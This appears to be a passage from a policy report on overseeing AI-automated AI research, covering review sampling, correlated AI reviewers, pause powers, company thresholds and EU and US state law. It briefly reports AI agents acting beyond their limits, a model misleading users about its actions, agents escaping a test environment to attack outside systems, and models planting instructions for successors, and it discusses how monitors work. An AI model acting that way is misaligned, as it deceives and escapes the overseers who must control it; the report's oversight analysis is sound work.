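On average, the reviewers would see only one of the 50 bad changes. The 64% chance holds only if they recognise every bad change they see. If they recognise half of them, the chance falls to about 40%.

Random checks work well against recurring faults. If an agent makes 50 bad changes every day, reviewing a random 2% of changes has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one within five days. But the same check has a 98% chance of missing a single serious bad change. A company would therefore do better to review every change to its graders, monitors and access rules, and to sample the rest.

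Review is already under pressure at ordinary software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completes. The company came close after ten months.

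By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

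The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not suddenly fall. This is somewhat reassuring, but the measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet, and people were examining less of the code. The evidence also comes from a single company with unlimited access to AI tools. Its changes were to customer software, and a subtle fault in training data could be much harder to notice than a broken feature.

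AI companies describe the same problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while the number of human review comments per line had fallen.

One proposal is for an independent auditor to examine the people responsible for the work instead of every change. The auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a new training recipe, and ask them to explain it without AI help, much like a thesis defence. A single piece can include hundreds of agent runs, so there would be far fewer pieces to examine than changes. If nobody on the team could explain how the piece works, development would stop until someone could. If the team failed repeatedly, releases that depend on its work would be withdrawn.

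This is only a proposal so far, and it doesn't establish that the work is safe, since a team can understand a change well and still misjudge its effects. The auditors also wouldn't expect anyone to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. But the proposal would give approval a definite meaning. European law, by contrast, requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems can understand them but hardly specifies how well.

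### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Many developers already use AI to help review code, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that this solved the problem of having too much code for the available reviewers. In its survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. The interviews suggest that developers turned to AI because they had too much to review, and they then had to check the AI's comments too.

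A more serious problem is that a model reviewing another model's work may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, shared an architecture, or were both accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also warns of affinity bias, a judge model's tendency to prefer answers from models that resemble it.

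Choosing reviewers from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

If n equally good reviewers give ratings and the developer averages them, they are worth as much as

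n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent reviewers, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2. Three with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Adding more reviewers of the first kind hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.77, or 1.3.

Suppose three AI reviewers check every change at the invented company, which has 50 bad changes a day, and each reviewer misses 10% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, a bad change gets past all three about once every 20 days. If they all miss the same ones, five bad changes get past them every day.

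These studies don't establish that the correlation holds for reviewing AI research, because forecasting is a different task and GPT-4o is an old model. Models may also agree on wrong answers because the questions are misleading or the official answer is debatable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that both made mistakes in the same places, even when the researchers used more powerful versions. Its results don't show whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the scoring guide or disagreement among the human raters.

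Still, the evidence is enough that a developer shouldn't treat several AI approvals as independent checks. This applies particularly when one family of models writes the data, grades it and looks for cheating, as Claude did in much of Anthropic's alignment research. Programs and human spot checks are less likely than another model to miss the same errors.

Developers can also measure the overlap directly by planting faults and recording which reviewers miss them. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal, called oversight red-teaming, in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage its research and tests whether the usual checks catch it. The results depend on which faults are planted, however. If the models that invent the faults come from the same family as the reviewers, they may leave out exactly the faults that those reviewers can't detect.

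### The power to stop and roll back

Finding a problem is of little use if nobody can stop the run in time. In 2026, agents being trained or tested repeatedly acted outside their limits before staff noticed. The Standard reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI tightened its rules in August. Automatic monitors check the model's activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security limit, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble.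 The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

In September, OpenAI went further and proposed safety cases for training runs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Nuclear plant operators have long had to write them. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should be able to justify training a system as well as releasing it. Justifying the training matters in an automated pipeline because a model can write data or code for its successor before the model itself is released.

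According to Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's guidelines include these steps:

1. People and programs review the training data, and staff check the graders and study earlier runs.
2. Staff test the model's alignment, including whether it recognises or games tests.
3. They contain and monitor the model, and avoid training on its written reasoning, which could teach it to hide its intentions from the monitors.
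4. Before the run, staff write dissents that imagine how it could go wrong.
5. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve it.
6. Staff keep the ability to pause the run and return to an earlier version, and investigate any incident.

This covers much of what a check needs, although a review of the data isn't a full record of which models produced it. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November it had introduced them, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

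Mowshowitz thinks the list is a big improvement, but doubts that it would be enough for a much more capable model. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with senior managers alone. Feakins and colleagues find significant limitations in the safety cases the AI field has produced so far. The company that wants to run the training also has a basic conflict of interest, because it both writes and judges the safety case. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee these decisions, but it belongs to the same organisation.

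OpenAI has shown that it can stop training. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and in September it halted training on its most advanced models for the rest of the month. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had sometimes misled users about its actions and gone beyond its instructions. But in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. A company that is falling behind its competitors may find the next pause harder to justify.

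Going back to an earlier version is harder than stopping. OpenAI hopes to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for new rounds of reinforcement learning. This would discard any faults introduced in the last rounds but keep any in the base model. If the faulty model has written data or code for other models, restoring its predecessor does not fix those models. The developer would have to trace them through lineage records and possibly retrain them, which Bodkin and colleagues warn is costly.

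## The companies' own thresholds for automated AI research

Lineage records, separate graders and careful human review cost money and slow research down, so a company has to decide when they become necessary. Several AI companies have tried to decide this in advance by publishing thresholds. Stricter precautions apply once AI does enough of the research or speeds it up enough. Anthropic has defined its threshold in unusual detail, and in November 2026 the company told investors that it had crossed that threshold.

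### Anthropic's definition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic can cross its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

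1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has ever kept up without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automation of research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
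3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

"Double" here refers to how fast models improve, not how much researchers get done. Anthropic gives the example of a company that each year triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the company would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If training compute still only tripled, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year.

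In the July version, Anthropic also clarified a case that had caused confusion. Suppose good ideas are running out, so a company would progress at half its old pace without AI but keeps up that pace with it. AI has doubled the company's speed, but Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace hasn't risen and may simply continue. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway progress. However, the company would still owe half its progress to AI, and its staff would have just as much trouble reviewing the work.

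Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the threshold again in April and July. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What follows when Anthropic crosses it

For this stage, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious research on protecting its systems from the world's best-equipped attackers. It would also log all critical work on AI development in one place and use AI to search the logs for security threats, misconduct by staff or models, and training that conflicts with the published constitution for its models. These logs could provide much of the information needed for a lineage record. Anthropic would also test its models' alignment systematically, and keep attacking its own safeguards until its staff are better at finding weaknesses than all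 the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined.

Anthropic sets out its goals more fully in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, but describes them as "not hard commitments". It also recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer past the threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also allow for the possibility that its AI systems have tampered with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard by itself.

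Outside review is a firmer requirement. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions, at least one outside organisation must review each part of the unredacted text. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep its confidential information private, but Anthropic can't stop them from criticising the company.

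Crossing the threshold does not in itself stop any training. Anthropic commits to delaying its work in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

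Neither situation seems to apply in late 2026, because OpenAI has models of similar ability and nobody has shown that all the leading companies have contained the risk. A delay might matter most when the race is close and safety is doubtful, but in that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic's policy was stricter until February 2026. The company had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

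Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, so the public has to trust the company to do what it believes is right. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends flexible policies because AI changes fast, and argues that people should judge each revision on its merits. The April and July revisions to the threshold support the essay to some extent, since they dealt with real ambiguities. But a company that can move its own threshold will be most tempted to do so when it gets close. The board has to approve any change and Anthropic has to publish it, so the company can't move the threshold secretly, but it could still do so for its own convenience.

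### How Anthropic applied the threshold

In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the report in May and found that the evidence didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it, which METR later found was happening. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

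The August report rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests had become too easy for its models. METR agreed with the rating in November, although it thought the July models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The July policy doesn't require any measures when a model crosses that threshold.

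Anthropic changed its position on the main threshold within eight days, while preparing to sell shares to the public. In a prospectus filed on 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted by Cotra, but added that no existing model had crossed it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company also admitted that it had been slow to notice past increases in its research speed and warned that this could happen again.

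On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The next day, Cotra argued that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold, since METR had also attributed most of the increase to AI. Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed in a new version of the prospectus on 10 November, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. 80,000 Hours reports that the company based this on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

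Outsiders can't confirm the doubling from the published data, because the range around METR's benchmark estimate extends well below 2. 80,000 Hours reports that the philosopher Toby Ord gets only about 1.4, because he treats Claude Mythos as a one-off jump from a much larger training run. METR relied more on evidence that Anthropic redacted. It also compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace without much AI help. If Anthropic had ever progressed faster than it did in that period, it would need more than METR's doubling to meet the threshold.

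But Anthropic doesn't have to observe a doubling, because expecting one is enough. Its decision also implies that it thinks research is likely to keep accelerating, since the third condition requires this. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster research was too weak for this. Anthropic either thinks the feedback is stronger or expects more computing power to make up the difference.

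Anthropic has not said publicly what it will do. According to 80,000 Hours, it told investors only that it was evaluating the implications. HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos* describes the safety plan as already in operation, but does not identify any measure that Anthropic has started because of the announcement. In the 2 November filing, Anthropic said it was considering revising its policy to ensure that people stay in control of frontier model development.

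Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat that the analysis he promised on 5 November would also cover where Anthropic stands relative to its policy and what new safety and security steps it is taking. The analysis does not appear to have come out yet. Anthropic's next regular risk report is due by mid-February 2027, because the policy allows at most six months between reports.

The timing of the announcement made some people suspicious. HeadTopics reports that on the day before the shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of using safety to improve its image while rushing to build the technology it warns about. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), gives this criticism some support. According to his reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI develop better AI, and the company claims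 it would otherwise lose to its rivals. In a prospectus, the claim that a company's AI may soon build better AI both warns investors and attracts them. However, METR, which had no shares to sell, had already reached a similar view of the pace of AI progress.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has treated self-improvement as a danger since its first Preparedness Framework in 2023. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the company warned of a "concentrated burst of capability gains" that could be too fast for people to react to. The April 2025 version of the framework has two thresholds. A model reaches one of them, "High", if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

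The higher threshold, "Critical", means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would classify a model as Critical if it were a superhuman research agent, or if it allowed the company to produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained over several months. A High model requires stronger security. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

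The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two thresholds. The first applies once AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, though the framework gives no figure for "substantially". The second applies when a model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The framework calls for stronger protection against theft of the model's weights at both thresholds, with more protection at the second. Both companies may have revised these rules since 2025.

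| Company and version | Pace that counts as a crossing | Other route | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the baseline, observed or expected | Replacing all its research scientists and engineers | Planned safety measures, and outside review of heavily redacted reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | A superhuman research agent | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
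| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially faster than in the past | Automating the work of any team that improves AI | Stronger security for the model's weights |

The threshold with the strongest consequence is therefore also the hardest to reach. A company progressing three times as fast as before would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but could still be well short of OpenAI's Critical pace. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, is closer to what its systems can do. The "automated research intern" OpenAI announced in September sounds similar to the assistant in the High definition. But people still often had to step in on its longer tasks, so it is debatable whether it matches a strong mid-career engineer.

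### Limiting Claude's help to other developers

These thresholds concern a company's own research, but a customer could also use its models to build a rival system. In June 2026, Anthropic decided to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. It explained in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that recent models could accelerate their own development (quoted in Willison, 2026). Its examples of such requests included software for the first stage of training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips.

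Anthropic did not plan to tell users when this happened. Claude would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors or slightly adjusting the model's weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that if the company with the best model wants to slow down self-improvement, it should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. The frontier would then not advance "by definition", he argued, and no company would pull far ahead of the rest. He said Anthropic was instead keeping its best model for its own research and hindering others, so the frontier would keep moving and Anthropic's lead would grow. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he argued that Anthropic's actions didn't match its stated concern.

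He is right that the restriction would have increased Anthropic's advantage, but his alternative might only slow progress at the frontier, not stop it. The leading company's researchers could still make progress without their best model, and a competitor that used that model could overtake them. That competitor would then have to stop using its own best model, and the cycle would repeat. The alternative would also work only if every company that took the lead obeyed the rule.

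The secrecy seems harder to defend than the restriction. Users can switch to another tool if they see a refusal, but they may waste days looking for the mistake if Claude quietly gives them weakened code. An outside researcher testing Claude's ability to do AI research could also have unknowingly measured the weakened version and concluded that AI was further from automating that research than it was. Willison reports that Anthropic walked back the policy after widespread outrage among researchers.

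### Whether the threshold can warn in time

A change in the pace of AI progress takes months to show up in benchmark scores. Claude Mythos Preview alone put Anthropic about five months ahead of its previous trend. If the pace had doubled instead, Anthropic's models would have taken about five months to get that far ahead. Until then, a lasting doubling would be hard to distinguish from a single good model.

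The actual delay was longer. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, and Anthropic declared the threshold crossed 13 months later, after making progress that would have taken about two years at its old pace. If the pace doubled again and confirming it took another year, that year's progress would have taken four years at the old pace. OpenAI's rule for Critical has the same problem. After three months at five times the 2024 pace, a company would have made progress that would have taken 15 months in 2024, and the rule might require it to wait longer to be sure.

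Anthropic's policy partly avoids this with a rule that counts what the company expects to happen. The company could have used that rule in August, when its private figures already pointed to almost a doubling and it was close to finishing stronger models. It didn't declare the threshold crossed until November, after METR had published its report. Such a rule gives early warning only if the company is willing to act on an uncertain forecast, and a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement when acting on it would be expensive.

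In May, METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, meaning signs that change before the overall pace does. The share of research that Claude leads is a possible example, since it had already risen sharply by August. Such signs can also give false alarms, because a model may take over a lot of work without making the next model arrive much faster.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. An unnecessary pause in training can make a company lose its lead, so it is reasonable to want strong evidence first. Logging all development work too early does far less harm, and the logs would be useful anyway. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding measures. Logging and security research would be good candidates for such measures, because a company that starts them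 only after confirming a doubling will still be building its protections while its models improve at the faster pace.

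## What the law requires and what outside evaluators can see

The European Union and California already have binding rules for developers of the most capable models, and rules in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Companies cannot rewrite these rules as they can their own thresholds. How well the rules fit automated AI research depends partly on how they apply to models that a company uses only internally, to build the next one, and to student models trained from a teacher model. Student models matter because coverage under these laws depends mainly on computing power, and a student can pick up much of an expensive teacher's ability with very little of it.

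### The EU AI Act

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

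The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

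These duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The Act doesn't cover models used for research and development before that point. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A model that writes the training data for a commercial successor might meet this description, since the product depends on that model. The company could argue that this is ordinary research and development, and the Commission's guidelines don't settle the question.

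The gap is smaller for a model that the company later sells. The company must assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main pre-training run, so the duty covers any internal use before release. These duties might not apply at all to a powerful model that only the company's researchers ever use.

### How synthetic data counts towards the threshold

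When a company calculates whether a model has crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations, it must count those used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is public. Suppose it uses 8 × 10^24 operations for training and another 3 × 10^24 to have a teacher model write private data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk applies. The full 3 × 10^24 counts even if the company keeps only the best tenth of the text, because it had to generate all of it to make the selection. If the company makes the data public, only the 8 × 10^24 counts and the model stays below the threshold.

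The computing power used to train the teacher and reward models doesn't count. The Commission also accepts any estimate the company believes is accurate to within 30%, so a company whose true total was 1.1 × 10^25 could report 0.9 × 10^25 in good faith.

Generating text takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. A teacher with 100 billion weights could therefore generate about 15 trillion tokens with 3 × 10^24 operations, which is as much text as was used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3-Base. The examples used to train R1's students contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and generating them once took less than a thousandth of the computation set as the EU threshold. The rule on synthetic data therefore matters to developers who generate much of their pre-training text, but hardly at all to those who distil a model after pre-training.

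Another exemption fits automated research badly. Companies needn't count the computing power used for experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". If AI agents run the experiments and apply the lessons to the next training recipe themselves, it's possible that no human learned anything. The Commission's general rule is to count all computing power that contributed to a model's abilities, which suggests that these experiments should count. But the rule would be hard to apply here, because a company would have to trace which of thousands of experiments influenced the final model.

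### Students under EU law

A company's duties for a model probably also cover any models it distills from it. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it treats whatever a developer does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model. This is less clear if the distilled model had its own pre-training run.

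A company that trains someone else's model further takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. A student made this way usually falls below this threshold. For a model of a given size, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so if the original trained on 18 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 6 trillion more. That is about 1,400 times the 4.3 billion tokens that R1's students trained on in one pass, and those students still improved greatly at maths.

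The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, and the EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies can show compliance through an approved code of practice or by other adequate means.

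### What the American states require

The three state laws share much of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

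California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law deals with internal use much more directly than the EU guidelines do. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from models used internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of those risks.

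California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so the public never sees them. "Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime unsupervised or escapes control. A company doesn't have to report that its research has doubled in speed, or record which models generated its training data.

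The rules on reporting incidents leave a similar gap. A commentary in the National Law Review describes how more than 1,200 agents broke out of a developer's test environment in 2026 and attacked outside systems to pass a test. Under all three laws, a developer must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. Otherwise, it must report such an attack only if the agents deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The same criteria would apply to the OpenAI models that inserted instructions for future versions of themselves.

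### What New York removed from its law

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Two provisions in the first version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), directly concerned AI models building other models. One covered models distilled from a frontier model if their final training run cost more than $5 million in computing. The other required developers to test whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

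The final text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither provision. It also omits the original ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought it into line with California's law.

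The clause on distillation would have failed to cover many student models anyway. By a rough calculation, training the largest student model distilled from R1 cost thousands of dollars, not millions. The loss of the test for building another frontier model matters more, because that test would have required developers to examine this risk before release.

New York's final law still requires regular summaries of internal risks, but it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Crowell & Moring point out that the state laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use. But New York's law would apparently not cover a model that has no outside users and is built and run entirely outside the state. The law does let a new office in the state's financial regulator add reporting requirements, which could include figures on how much of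 a company's research is done by AI.

### Illinois and the first required audits

Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

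The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the state Senate, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year that has no financial interest in the developer. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can make the auditor read them on site and restrict its notes. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with redactions.

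These audits check whether the developer has complied with the law and has proper internal controls, although Morrison Foerster calls them safety audits of models. A developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Annual audits are also slow compared with the research, because an Anthropic model could be trained, help build its successor and be replaced between two audits.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
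|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Model used only to build the next one | Unclear | Covered | Covered if built or run partly in the state | Covered |
| Student distilled from a covered model | Usually only if the same company made it | Only if it passes the threshold itself | Same as California | Same as California |
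| Deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on severity, under the code of practice | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | AI Office can evaluate models | No required audit | No required audit | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

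For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, while a $3 million fine in New York would be less than an hour's revenue.

### What embedded evaluators would need

None of the state laws requires a company to admit an outsider while it is training a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such access in September 2026 and named METR as a suitable evaluator, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic committed to the proposal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI has since agreed to admit four outside assessors. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed is separate, and Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that work on it began well before the company's commitment.

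That study shows that evaluators would need to run the unreleased models that help build the next generation, as METR did, rather than just see their scores. They would also need training records to find out which models wrote and graded the data, and whether more computing power explains a sudden improvement.

Records rarely show why a team skipped a test or overruled a warning, so evaluators also need to talk to staff they choose themselves. The law only partly protects those staff. California protects safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so an employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has approved may be taking a risk.

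The right to publish is the hardest to agree on. The state laws support part of Anthropic's case for redacting METR's report, since they let developers remove trade secrets and security information from the documents they must publish. But developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. METR's report isn't one of those documents, so these conditions probably don't apply to it.

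A company could protect its trade secrets from competitors and still let a regulator or a second evaluator read the full report in confidence, much as an Illinois auditor will read unredacted documents. Anthropic's policy already requires an outside review when Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report, and Anthropic could treat METR's report the same way. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but it would no longer depend on one evaluator's judgement and the company's choice of what to show.

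### The dispute over binding rules

The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves, ETV Bharat reports. Its executive order on frontier models set up a voluntary scheme and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power qualifies a model as frontier, according to Crowell & Moring.

A practical argument for this approach is that fixed rules soon go out of date. If software efficiency triples every year, then in roughly two years a developer could use about 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today, and the new model would fall outside the state laws. If efficiency grew ninefold a year, this would take about one year. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Laws can provide for updates, however. The Commission can change the EU threshold, and California's Department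 of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the state's definitions. Such updates may still be too slow if research keeps accelerating.

Critics can also point to duplication between state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and European rules take similar approaches but differ in which models and companies they cover and how quickly developers must report incidents. A federal law could fix much of this while keeping the rules binding. All three states let their regulators accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, although under the Senate's text Illinois would do so only if the federal standard also required independent audits.

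A more basic weakness of voluntary promises is that keeping them puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same. OpenAI complained of this after it paused training. The state laws help by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Fining companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. The EU largely avoids this problem by setting the main duties itself.

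The National Law Review commentary suggests a rule aimed more directly at automated research. A company would need documented human approval before a model could modify itself or build its successor, and a named senior person would be responsible for the system and have the authority to pause it. The rule is based on financial regulation, which requires brokers to name the people who supervise their trading software. It would be simple to write into law and wouldn't depend on a computing threshold. But a trading error usually causes a visible loss quickly, while a fault in training data may stay hidden until several later models have learned from it. The person who signs the approval would therefore need good lineage records and enough time to understand them.
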